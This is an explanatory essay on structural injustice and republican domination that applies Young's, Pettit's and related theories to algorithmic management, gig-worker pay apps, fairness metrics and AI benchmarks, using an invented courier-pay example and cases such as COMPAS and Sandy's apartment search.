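# Structural domination and structural injustice in automated socio-technical systems

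## Basic terms and an example of pay set by competing apps

Structural injustice and structural domination are concepts in political philosophy. Both concern people whose social position leaves them few options or little say over their own lives, even when nobody set out to put them in that position. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) developed the best-known account of structural injustice. On her account, it exists when social processes expose large groups to domination or deprivation while widening the options of others. Domination is the central concept of republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom unrelated to the US Republican Party. Its present-day defenders mostly understand domination as subjection to unchecked power, which is power to interfere in people's choices that those people do not control, even if nobody uses it. "Structural domination"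 covers domination that comes from a social structure and not only from a particular person or organisation.

Philosophers developed much of this theory by studying slavery, patriarchy, wage labour and the clothing trade. Software now sets pay and prices, sorts job applicants and decides on benefits, and this can leave people worse off without anyone having chosen the result.

### Structures and positions

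A social structure is a lasting pattern of rules, norms, resources and positions. People act within this pattern, and their actions reproduce it. A position is a place in the pattern, such as tenant or courier, and it determines much of what the person who holds it can do.

In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the philosopher Sally Haslanger uses a chess piece to explain the difference between a position and its occupant. A player moves a particular piece of wood, but the rules of chess fix how anything that counts as a rook can move. Families have positions too. When Haslanger's son was small, her signature on a school permission slip allowed him to go on the trip. A signature from his friend Aidan would have been a pretence, because Aidan was not in the position of parent.

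Law creates that parental power, but much social structure rests on habit. Haslanger builds on the work of William Sewell, who described structures as consisting of shared ways of understanding the world and resources such as money, land and knowledge, each keeping the other in place. In her example, people who regard something edible as food grow it, sell it and learn to cook it, and once it is in every market, it seems obvious that it is food. Nobody has to intend this result. Some relations in a structure have no name. For example, Haslanger's adopted daughter has a birth sister, and there is no generally accepted word in American family life for that sister's relation to Haslanger.

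Maeve McKeown, one of the book's editors, objects to merging structure and action in this way. She treats them as separate things that affect each other, because she thinks merging them hides who has the power to change a structure and fails to use it.

Every structure both constrains and enables people, so Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, concludes that constraint alone does not make a structure unjust. Injustice depends on how the structure constrains and enables people, and on how this affects their opportunities. She includes incentives as well as rules, because a structure can make an action easy for some people and ruinous for others without forbidding it to anyone. An app, for example, can leave a courier free to log off but make doing so expensive.

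Unjust structures also tend to last. People who depart too far from accepted practice risk being misunderstood or excluded, and those who gain power from a practice can use that power to keep their position. Equipment can also hold a practice in place. Haslanger mentions classrooms with desks bolted to the floor in rows, which makes it hard to hold a discussion in a circle. She lists algorithms, along with pots and vehicles, among the technology that everyday practices rely on. She adds that furniture can be unbolted and technology redesigned.

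### Software and the organisations around it

A socio-technical system is software together with the people, organisations, contracts and laws that make it work. Engineers who study accidents have used the idea for decades. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on risk evaluation, includes human operators, organisational structures, work processes and the external environment in its definition. NIST, the US standards agency, describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical".

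The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows why it is useful to study the whole socio-technical system, because inspecting the code alone would have missed most of what went wrong. Over two years in the 1980s, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, which contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the causes as software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator ignored the machine's cryptic error messages because she had grown used to them and most had nothing to do with patient safety.

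Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, pay and discipline workers. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it a little more broadly, as software that fully or partly automates tasks that human managers traditionally did. The software need not involve AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of such tools, from drawing up work schedules to tracking location and keeping performance leaderboards. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the definition is so broad. A firm that schedules shifts by software counts even if a human manager decides everything else. In every country surveyed,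 tools for punishing poor performance were less common than tools for rewarding good performance.

Delivery and ride-hailing apps use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), which puts the number of people who work through apps in the European Union at about 43 million. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for such work, including standards on pay and algorithmic management. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations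 to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that three had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia).

### An invented example

The following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

Three delivery apps serve one city. They share 900 couriers and together receive 2,700 orders an hour, so a courier makes 3 deliveries an hour. Each app pays $5 an order, so a courier earns $15 an hour. Then 300 more people sign up as couriers, perhaps because a nearby warehouse has closed. The number of orders stays the same, and couriers now spend part of each hour waiting. Each app runs a program that cuts the fee by 10% when couriers are idle. All three programs detect the idle couriers and cut the fee.

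| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 900 | 1,200 |
| Orders an hour, all apps | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Deliveries an hour, each courier | 3 | 2.25 |
| Fee per order | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| Hourly earnings | $15.00 | about $10.13 |

Hourly earnings have dropped by almost a third, to $10.13, but nobody chose that figure. No manager even needed to know it, since the programs work with fees per order. The newcomers wanted work, and any one of them, joining the original 900 at the old fee, would have lowered everyone else's hourly earnings by less than two cents. The customers ordered dinner as before.

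The loss is also hard to divide between its causes. If we count the new couriers first, they bring earnings down from $15 to $11.25, and the fee cut accounts for only about $1.13 more. If we count the fee cut first, it accounts for $1.50. The total loss is the same either way, but the shares differ because the two changes multiply, and there is no mathematical reason to count one before the other.

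A single app could do little to reverse the loss. Suppose each app handles a third of the orders, and one of them goes back to paying $5 an order and somehow keeps all its customers. It pays an extra $450 an hour, or 37.5 cents for each of the 1,200 couriers. To restore earnings of $15 an hour, all three apps would have to pay about $6.67 an order, a third more than they paid before the newcomers arrived.

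The low pay comes with the position of courier. If one courier quits and an equally quick one takes over, the new courier also earns $10.13.

### Three senses of responsibility

People who hear a story like this tend to ask who is responsible. They may be asking who caused the loss, who is to blame for it, or who has a duty to put it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes these senses, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another.

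A person can cause harm without being blameworthy. Someone who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch may not be blameworthy if they had no reason to expect it. A young child can also cause harm without having the capacities that blame presupposes.

A person can have a duty to put something right without being to blame for it, or even having caused it. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning may have a duty to attempt a rescue, even if they had no part in the accident. Young notes that under strict liability, a person can be legally liable when their property accidentally damages someone else's, even though they neither intended the damage nor could control it.

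Blame has the most demanding conditions. According to the encyclopedia's entry on *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts share at least three. The person must have had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, been able to know what their action might lead to, and been free to act differently. When many people each contribute a little, it is hard to find anyone who clearly meets all three conditions. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and the Therac-25 is a standard case of it.

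In the courier example, the 300 newcomers helped cause the fall in pay, but each contributed almost nothing and could hardly have foreseen the result. The managers who approved the 10% rule are better candidates for blame. They could have predicted that fees would fall whenever work was slack, though perhaps not that two rival programs would cut fees at the same moment. The example so far leaves open whether they were free to choose a different rule.

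### Three variants

The numbers are the same in each of the following variants. What changes is who, if anyone, could have made them different.

In variant A, one owner controls the pay rule on all three apps and can change it without anyone's consent, including the couriers'. The owner could put the fee back to $5 tomorrow or cut it to $3. The owner may also be kind, or just busy, and never change the rule again.

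In variant B, the apps belong to three separate companies. Any app that paid more would have to charge more for delivery, and it would lose its customers to its rivals. A manager can still enter a higher fee in the settings, but the company could not keep it there and stay in business.

Young describes factory owners in the clothing trade who offer a similar defence. They say they have little choice about wages because competitors constantly try to undercut them and they are already close to insolvency. She takes this plea seriously, at least from small firms at the bottom of the supply chain, though she still wants owners punished when they break labour law. The plea would be much less convincing from the big brands at the top, which usually make large profits. This matters because variant B simply stipulates competitive pressure, whereas a real delivery company would need to show that it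 cannot pay more.

Even in variant B, someone outside the market may be able to help. Young mentions the usual argument for state-enforced labour standards, that a common floor protects decent employers from less scrupulous ones. A legal minimum fee would bind all three apps, so none would lose customers to another by paying it. Together they might still lose some orders if delivery became more expensive for everyone.

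Variant C is like variant B, except that learning programs set the fees and nobody wrote the 10% rule. Each company's program tries out different fees, records what happens to profits and moves towards the more profitable fees. When the new couriers arrive, all three programs settle on $4.50. The managers may not be able to explain why. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers whose firms used algorithmic management reported that they could not follow the logic of its decisions or recommendations, and 28% that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one. Someone at each company bought the program, set profit as its goal and could switch it off. But a manager who switched it off and set the fee by hand would face the same customers and the same two rivals as in variant B.

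A courier's income is the same in all three variants, so income alone gives no reason to distinguish them. Theories of domination and of structural injustice do give reasons, but they differ over which differences count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a continuing dispute over whether only agents (individuals and organised groups) can dominate, or whether markets and social norms can too. People who think only agents can dominate can point to the owner in variant A, but in variant B they must either find an agent behind the competition or say that the couriers suffer from something other than domination. People who agree about variant B may still disagree about variant C, because they can differ over whether a learning program is a kind of boss, a tool of the company that installed it, or part of the market.

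## Young's account of structural injustice and its use on AI

Young popularised the term "structural injustice" only in the 2000s. Her earlier book, *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), relied on two other terms, domination and oppression. Some writers on AI draw on the earlier book, some on the later work, and some on both.

### Domination and oppression

In her 1990 book, Young says that people suffer domination when institutions keep them from taking part in decisions about what they do or the conditions in which they do it. This overlaps with the republican idea of unchecked power, but republicans focus on the power to interfere, while Young focuses on who has a say. Domination in her sense is very common. In a chapter later republished as *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), she says that most people in advanced capitalist countries do not regularly take part in decisions that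 affect the conditions of their lives.

Oppression, a constraint separate from domination, stops people from developing and using their abilities, or from expressing their needs, thoughts and feelings. A well-paid engineer with no vote in her company's decisions may be dominated in Young's sense and still have every chance to develop her skills.

People traditionally used the word "oppression" for tyranny, and Young mentions South Africa under apartheid. She follows the left-wing movements of the 1960s and 1970s in using it also for harm that comes from "the everyday practices of a well-intentioned liberal society". Most of the people who carry on these practices are simply doing their jobs. An oppressed group therefore need not face a group of oppressors, though Young holds that some other group always has privileges in relation to it. She divides oppression into five kinds, which she calls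 faces:

- Exploitation is the steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to the benefit of another group.
- Marginalisation is the exclusion from useful social life of people whom the system of labour cannot or will not use.
- Powerlessness is the condition of people who take orders, rarely give them, and have little chance to develop skills or use their own judgement at work.
- Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group treats its own experience and culture as the norm and everyone else as deviant.
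- Violence is a form of oppression when members of a group live under threat of attack because their society makes such attacks possible and even acceptable.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) places this theory within Young's broader challenge to the liberal view of justice as the fair distribution of goods. Young accepts that distribution matters, but if a state redistributes the proceeds of exploitation without changing working arrangements, the exploitation continues. A welfare payment relieves poverty, but the people who depend on it may have to submit to officials with intrusive and often arbitrary authority, and may still have nothing useful to do.

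Only social groups can suffer oppression in this sense. A social group, such as women or Black Americans, has a history and a status that shape its members' sense of who they are. People who drive the same make of car are what Young calls an aggregate, a set of individuals who share an attribute.

### The definition, clause by clause

Young left *Responsibility for Justice* unfinished. It was published in 2011, after her death, with a foreword by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the book, Young says structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities. At the same time, these processes enable others to dominate, or give them a wide range of opportunities to develop and exercise their own capacities.

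The harm has to come from social processes, so a theft or a beating is a different kind of wrong. It also has to threaten large groups, so one household's trouble counts only if many others in the same position face the same thing. The threat is enough, even if the harm never arrives. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's book, welcomes this part of the definition because it counts vulnerable people as victims. The two threats in the definition roughly match the domination and oppression of the 1990 book.

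The clause about other people's gains is harder to defend. Wolff grants that domination may require a dominator, but he doubts that deprivation requires a beneficiary, since some social processes could leave everyone worse off. Anyone who gains from another person's deprivation would also seem to have an obvious duty to compensate that person. The concept was introduced to address a puzzle about who is responsible, and such a duty would remove the puzzle. He prefers to read the definition as a sufficient condition, so that whatever meets it is structural injustice, but there may be other cases.

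Young writes that structural injustice comes about as many people and institutions pursue their own goals, "for the most part within the limits of accepted rules and norms". The 'for the most part' allows for some wrongdoing.

### Sandy's search for an apartment

Young's best-known example is Sandy, a fictional woman. Young (2003) tells Sandy's story at length in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a lecture that contains an early version of the theory.

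Sandy is a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from work. A developer buys her run-down building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to move. She looks for somewhere closer to the mall, and a letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few apartments there are very expensive. The ones she can afford are so far away by bus that she needs a car. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years.

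After two months, with the eviction date approaching, Sandy settles for a one-bedroom apartment a 45-minute drive from work. The children will share the bedroom and she will sleep in the living room. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which is a typical policy. Sandy has spent her savings on the down payment for the car and now faces homelessness.

Young thinks that Sandy suffers an injustice, although nobody in the story has wronged her. Sandy has a steady job, looks after her children and follows the accepted rules. Her situation is not sheer bad luck either, because a shortage of decent, affordable housing is predictable in a city with a healthy capitalist economy and no large-scale non-profit investment in housing. Renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, developers and transport planners all help produce the shortage through their normal behaviour.

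The story also illustrates four features of social structure. One is that structure constrains people, and some of the constraints are physical. Past planners decided where to put the highways and railway lines, and Sandy has to search for a home in the city that resulted. Young calls these lasting effects of earlier actions "practico-inert", a term she borrows from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre.

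Structure also consists of positions. As a renter, Sandy has far fewer options than the owner of an apartment complex or the head of a zoning board, though Young points out that they face constraints too.

Structures exist only in what people do, including what Sandy does. She wants to live in the suburbs partly because many people regard them as more comfortable than the city centre. When people act on that view, the suburbs get better schools and shops, while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and resources and come to seem less safe. The same preference, acting through the housing market, helps make suburban apartments too expensive for Sandy.

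Finally, the results are often unintended. Presumably nobody wants tenants to cut back on food and dental care to pay the rent. But once many tenants have to do so, landlords, employers and charities take it as a given when they make plans.

Young distinguishes structural injustice from wrongs done by individuals and wrongs done by the state. Sandy would have a complaint against her landlord if he had thrown her out in breach of her lease, and against the city if it had passed a law to drive poor families out. In structural cases, it is usually impossible to trace which person's action caused which part of the result. Some people who buy renovated city apartments may know that they contribute to pushing out poorer renters, but no one can say that their purchases caused Sandy's landlord to sell.

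The legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou thinks this puts too little blame on the state. As Browne and McKeown explain in their introduction, she compares Sandy with a real man, Marcell, who tried to work his way off welfare and get a university education, and whom state bureaucracy kept in poverty. In his case she points to particular legal rules that look legitimate but make workers more vulnerable, and private employers systematically exploit that vulnerability. McKeown sorts structural injustices by whether powerful agents could prevent them or want them to continue, and she counts homelessness as avoidable because rich states could end it. These criticisms suggest that Young's category has fewer pure examples than Sandy's story implies, though they leave the category itself intact.

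### Fair outputs in unjust conditions

Computer scientists often look for bias with a fairness metric, a mathematical measure of how an algorithm's results or errors differ between groups. The best-known dispute over these metrics is about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Defenders of the program replied that it was well calibrated, meaning that among people with the same score, about the same percentage of Black and white defendants reoffended.

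In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that most fairness metrics rest on the assumption that justice is a matter of distribution, whether of loans, jobs or prediction errors. An algorithm can therefore satisfy these metrics while the conditions that make people vulnerable to its decisions stay the same.

Kasirzadeh's example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a fast-growing city. A company called the Tech Giant has moved in, and its well-paid employees are buying up property. Mandy's landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and raise the rent, and she can no longer afford to rent anywhere. She applies for a bank loan, which an algorithm now allocates with the company's involvement. Under public pressure, the company has made the algorithm satisfy an equal-opportunity metric. Mandy receives the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has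 put social justice into practice. But Mandy's rent and wages have not changed, and she will probably fall into debt.

An audit for biased outputs would find nothing wrong here, because the algorithm treated Mandy well by its own standard and may even have favoured people like her. Kasirzadeh would keep fairness metrics, but she thinks their moral weight depends on whether anyone is also dealing with the source of the problem.

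Mandy's case is less like Sandy's than it first appears. Kasirzadeh describes the injustice as the sum of many people's arguably blameless actions, but she also identifies the Tech Giant's effect on living conditions as its key cause. Young distinguished structural injustice from harm caused by a powerful institution's specific policies, and much of Mandy's trouble seems to be harm of that second kind. This objection doesn't affect Kasirzadeh's point about metrics, since a fair loan would help Mandy just as little if twenty small companies had driven up the rent.

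Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, start from a case of biased outputs. US hospitals used an algorithm to find patients with complex medical needs and invite them to special treatment programmes. In 2019, researchers found that it selected Black patients less often than equally ill white patients. The algorithm predicted medical spending equally well for both races, and its developers had treated spending as a measure of need. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

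Himmelreich and Lim then ask why the spending differs. Doctors may respond less to Black patients because of stereotypes they do not know they hold. White patients in many areas live closer to hospitals and clinics. Black Americans also trust the medical system less on average, for reasons that are largely unclear. None of these explanations requires a racist programmer or even a consciously racist doctor.

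In this case, the developers could make the algorithm select patients more fairly by having it predict illness instead of spending. But the distances, stereotypes and distrust would remain, and would affect the next program trained on the same records. A structural explanation adds to a finding of bias mainly because it helps investigators see where else to look, and sometimes what to expect before a system goes into use.

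Himmelreich and Lim also think structural injustice makes fairness difficult to assess. Fairness requires treating like cases alike, but when two job applicants have had very different opportunities, an employer may not be able to tell which of their differences would exist in a just society. A university that applies the same test-score threshold to everyone treats applicants alike in one sense but disadvantages those whose schools had fewer resources.

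### Whether AI is part of the structure

Himmelreich and Lim raise the possibility that AI may be part of the structure of society itself, as well as a tool that hospitals and banks use within an unjust society. They use the terms of John Rawls, the American philosopher who held that the primary subject of justice is the "basic structure", meaning a society's major institutions and the way they distribute rights, duties and advantages. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the basic structure includes. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin, for example, argued that Rawls had neglected the family, which greatly shapes women's opportunities.

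Iason Gabriel argues that society's basic structure now consists of socio-technical systems and that AI is part of it. If he is right, people could demand a justification for AI as they can for the tax system, and checking that each hospital or bank uses its software properly would not be enough. Himmelreich and Lim leave the question open, allowing that existing theories of justice may be able to treat AI like any other tool.

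Young's wider notion of structure makes it easier to include software. She counts roads and buildings as structure because past decisions about them limit what people can do now. Software that thousands of people must use to find work or claim a benefit has a similar effect. Unlike roads, some programs adjust themselves, but this is probably not a serious difficulty for Young's claim that structures exist only in human action. These programs still depend on people to install them, keep them running and respond to what they do.

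In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) accepts Gabriel's view and describes how society and AI systems influence each other. Developers build existing prejudices into systems through the data they use, and the systems then affect how people see and treat one another. A hiring algorithm that rejects someone also affects what the job would have made possible, such as a lease or a pension. Naudts therefore wants to assess a system's effect on a person's overall prospects as well as its individual decisions.

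### The faces of oppression in digital systems

Naudts finds all five kinds of oppression in the digital environment. His examples of exploitation include workers in low-income countries who label violent or sexual content, often with little or no psychological support, so that others can have safer products. He also mentions delivery drivers, whose pay and dismissal depend on automated systems they cannot inspect or control. He applies powerlessness to people who have no say over what data others collect or how they use it.

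His example of marginalisation is the app Streetbump, which used the motion sensors in residents' phones to report potholes to the city of Boston. As few as 16% of people in some groups, particularly older people, had smartphones. The app could have processed every report correctly and still overlooked their streets. An audit comparing how it treated different users would not have detected this, because the people it disadvantaged were not users.

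Airport body scanners illustrate both cultural imperialism and violence. Their designers assumed a standard male or female body, so the machines wrongly flag some transgender travellers as security threats. Any traveller may face an intrusive search after a false alarm, but transgender travellers have reason to expect such a search and may give up travelling to avoid it.

Naudts adopts a formulation of domination that Young developed later, under the influence of Philip Pettit, the leading republican theorist. It is close to the republican idea of unchecked power. A company that can rewrite its algorithm at will has such power over its users, even if it never does so. This kind of domination, too, may exist without any biased output.

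Naudts warns against describing every digital disadvantage as oppression. Algorithms often sort people into categories that have no name and change from week to week. Members of these categories may lose opportunities unjustly, but they usually have no common history and do not face the same barrier everywhere they go, so in Young's terms they are an aggregate. Naudts thinks they still have a claim of justice and suggests the term "digital vulnerability" for their condition.

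*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) is about the benchmarks people use to judge AI systems. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. Developers use benchmarks to decide what to improve, customers to choose a product, and regulators to judge whether one is fit for use. An earlier study by Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. A developer who trains a model to do well on such a benchmark has little reason to pay for data about other places.

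Branford and Kraft identify four of Young's five faces of oppression in this practice. They see exploitation where researchers everywhere work to raise scores, while a few rich laboratories can turn the improvements into products and prestige. Marginalisation affects people who work on less widely used languages or cannot afford the computing power to compete. Powerlessness affects the workers who label test data, the public, which has to take the scores on trust, and even skilled researchers, who must pursue goals that others have set. Cultural imperialism occurs when one group's judgement, for example about which language is toxic, becomes the standard for everyone.

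They mention violence only as an indirect effect. They also set domination aside, because they would have to examine the AI industry's political influence and lobbying in detail to establish it. They classify the situation as an avoidable structural injustice, in McKeown's sense. Most people in the field mean well and nobody designed the competition as a whole, but the harms are now foreseeable and the leading laboratories have the power to reduce them.

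This argument applies to findings of bias, because tests for bias are benchmarks too. If the people who write them share a narrow view of what counts as a harmful answer, a model can pass and still serve other people badly.

The comparison with oppression fits some of these groups better than others. Data workers with low pay, strict instructions and no authority closely resemble the people Young called powerless. University researchers do not, because Young defined powerlessness by contrast with professionals, who have expertise, respect and some control over their daily work. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that researchers complicate the distinction. A small laboratory that cannot afford to compete may have a reasonable complaint about how its field works, but Naudts's warning about the word "oppression" seems to apply.

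### Injustice or bad luck

All these diagnoses assume that we can tell an injustice from a misfortune when nobody has done anything wrong. Some critics think the concept of structural injustice is too vague for that. Himmelreich and Lim report the complaint that theories of structural injustice specify no causal mechanism and amount to loose conjecture, perhaps with a political motive. In *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*, Bulgan and Gentile (2024) describe a related challenge from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares structural harms to natural disasters. Nobody resents an earthquake, and Estlund asks whether resentment makes any more sense when a harmful social structure has no wrongdoer behind it. He still regards structural injustice as an essential concept.

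To show the difficulty, Bulgan and Gentile adapt the story of Sandy. In their version, Jane, a single mother of three, loses her job as a part-time store clerk and can no longer pay her rent. She finds an apartment in a public housing project, but a few weeks later an earthquake makes it uninhabitable. Bulgan and Gentile think she clearly suffers some form of injustice. A sceptic could reply that losing a home to an earthquake is a misfortune rather than an injustice.

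Young's answer is that Sandy's trouble, unlike a lightning strike, has social causes and was predictable. She says in a footnote that the distinction is very important but that she has no space to defend it. Social causes and predictability are not enough to make a harm unjust. Wolff imagines millions of shoppers who start to buy online, so that shops in malls lose income. The loss has social causes and was predictable, but it is not obviously unjust if the shops still make a decent profit. He also describes villagers who all burn fallen wood from the forest and fill the air with smoke. The smoke is a structural harm that they have good reason to address, but it need not be an injustice.

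Wolff proposes a more demanding test with four conditions: there must be a social structure, some process that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard the harm as unjust. He suggests several such reasons but does not claim that the list is complete. The harm may fall on people who were already disadvantaged. It may upset plans that people had good reason to rely on, as when a family moves house for a bus service that the operator then cuts. Or it may be grossly out of proportion, as when a small change in the tax code puts small companies out of business.

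Himmelreich and Lim give a similar answer, separating the explanation of a harm from the judgement that it is unjust. Structural explanations are common in the social sciences, and researchers can check them against evidence, for example by testing whether distance from hospitals affects medical spending. The judgement comes from a theory of justice.

This reply answers the charge that the causal claims are mere conjecture. It also means accepting that the word "structural" does not distinguish injustice from bad luck, and people with different theories of justice will draw that line in different places. Wolff discusses white working-class supporters of Donald Trump who believed that social structures had unfairly held them back. Their argument had the same form as Young's, and assessing their claim requires asking whether they were harmed and what would make that harm unjust.

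In Jane's case, the earthquake was bad luck, but her lack of savings, a secure job or anywhere else to go was at most partly bad luck. That lack explains why the same earthquake would have harmed a wealthier family less. The test therefore gives a usable answer, though it does not settle Estlund's question about resentment.

### Young's verdict on the couriers

In all three variants of the courier example, the couriers have no say in how the apps set their pay, so they suffer domination by the standard of Young's 1990 book. But her later account distinguishes between the variants.

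In variant A, the fee cut is one powerful owner's policy, so Young would treat it as an ordinary wrong, if it is a wrong, and the couriers can direct their complaint at the owner. They also wait longer for orders, but that is because 300 newcomers have arrived. If couriers put up with the owner's terms because there is little other work in the city, that lack of work may be a structural injustice too.

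Variant B, with three competing companies, fits Young's account best. Everyone pursues ordinary goals within accepted rules, and together they produce a result that nobody chose. Some people also gain from it. The 50-cent cut on 2,700 orders an hour costs the couriers a total of $1,350 an hour, and this money goes to the companies or, if competition forces them to pass it on, to their customers.

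Whether the result is unjust depends on facts the example leaves out. A student who delivers food for spare cash has lost some income but probably not the means to develop her capacities. A former warehouse worker who now has to work every evening to pay the rent may well have lost those means. If most couriers are like him, the case meets Young's definition and Wolff's condition about people who were already disadvantaged.

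Young would have no reason to judge variant C differently, since the couriers occupy the same position and have the same options. Her verdict does not depend on how we classify the learning programs.

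## Domination as another agent's unchecked power

On Philip Pettit's republican account, whether the couriers suffer domination depends on who or what sets their pay, because only an agent can dominate.

### From a single choice to a free person

In his draft *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts his account of domination with a single choice. A choice is a set of options of which the person can take exactly one. Differences that do not matter to the person do not create separate options. If someone wants to complain to a newspaper and does not care whether she sends a letter or an email, the two count as one option.

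Another agent interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who crushes your bicycle removes the option of riding it, and someone who slashes a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair. Someone who convinces you that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option. Attaching a penalty to an option also counts as replacing it.

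An agent dominates a person in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Pettit imagines an employee whose boss can fire her for speaking out for or against the government. At election time, the boss lets her say what she likes. She speaks without being punished, but she needed permission that he could have withheld. Republicans traditionally call such power arbitrary. By this Pettit means only that the power is unchecked, so a boss with excellent reasons for everything he does may still have arbitrary power.

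Republicans disagree about what counts as a check. According to Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, some think the person subject to the power must control it herself, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by her allies or by suitable laws. Both groups agree that the check must work whatever the two parties want, so a boss who is very unlikely to fire anyone is still unchecked.

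Frank Lovett held in a 2010 book that publicly known and reliably enforced rules are enough to prevent domination, even if the powerful wrote them for their own benefit. He accepted that apartheid might have ceased to be domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt, 2015) explains that most republicans instead ask whether something compels the powerful to respect the interests of the people under them. By that standard, a company bound to apply a published pay formula to everyone might still dominate its workers, even if it would not by Lovett's.

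For Pettit, domination is a clear wrong when it affects a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a particular society, such as speaking, moving house and entering into contracts. Everyone must be able to exercise them at the same time, and the law must define them in a way that makes this possible. A free person has adequate protection in these choices, and the same protection as everyone else. Protection is adequate if it passes Pettit's "eyeball test", which requires that people can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. This does not require total protection. For example, the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

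Fear is a sign of domination only if it comes from someone's power to interfere in your choices. Lovett and Pettit give the example of someone with the deciding vote on your pay rise. You may have good reason to defer to that person, but not because they have the power to interfere in your choices. This example makes the account harder to apply to pay.

### Awareness

People can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who discovers years later that another person had unchecked power over her learns that she was less free than she thought. Pettit holds that a dominator must know he has the means to interfere, because otherwise he cannot choose to use them and so lacks the power.

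In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) describes a man who walks through a park without knowing that there is a gun in his bag. On Pettit's account, he does not dominate the other visitors. Nor does a man who knows about his gun dominate a visitor he has not noticed, even if he has not noticed the visitor only because the visitor took care to stay out of sight.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly the kind of external constraint republicans demand, and that such a power will probably be discovered. Pettit accepts that it probably will, but thinks this shows only that domination is likely to begin. He distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the mere possibility that an agent with such power will emerge. The reply is consistent but of little help to the person hiding from the gunman, who already has to plan her evening around him.

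### Kolodny's alternative

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that people object to slavery and caste because they involve subordination, which means standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can be an inferior by being under another's power, by having less power than others over third parties, or by receiving less respect for no good reason. These inequalities matter less when they are brief, easy to escape or limited to one setting. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) gives the example of a flight attendant's authority over passengers.

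Pettit holds that subordination requires the people involved to register the difference in power. The stronger person uses it or welcomes it, or the weaker person submits. He illustrates this with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald felt nothing but goodwill towards Nora and regretted the power that the law gave him, that would end her subordination but not his domination, because he could still change his mind. Pettit therefore thinks that ending domination requires law, not just a change of attitude.

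Kolodny also holds that only a human being can subordinate another, and that it is a category mistake to rank a person below a company or a state, though the officials who act for a state may still be a citizen's superiors. Pettit can accept this about rank, but he thinks companies and states have wills of their own and can therefore dominate. For people who work through an app, the difference is practical. They may never meet anyone from the company to whom they could feel inferior, but the company may still be able to block their accounts.

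### Why the dominator must be an agent

Pettit and Lovett accept that social structures matter, since most dominators get their power from law and custom. They mention the northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act in the United States, and the employers who refused to hire women and so made them more dependent on marriage. These people share moral responsibility for the domination, but the slave owners and husbands are the ones who dominate. Structures dominate only in a derived sense, by enabling agents to dominate.

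Lovett defends this restriction with a story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from his 2010 book. In an imaginary society, the law allows slavery, but no one owns slaves. Later, slaves arrive from abroad, and the law supports their masters' rights over them. Later still, the masters repent and free them. Lovett expects readers to agree that there was domination only while the masters had slaves, although the law never changed.

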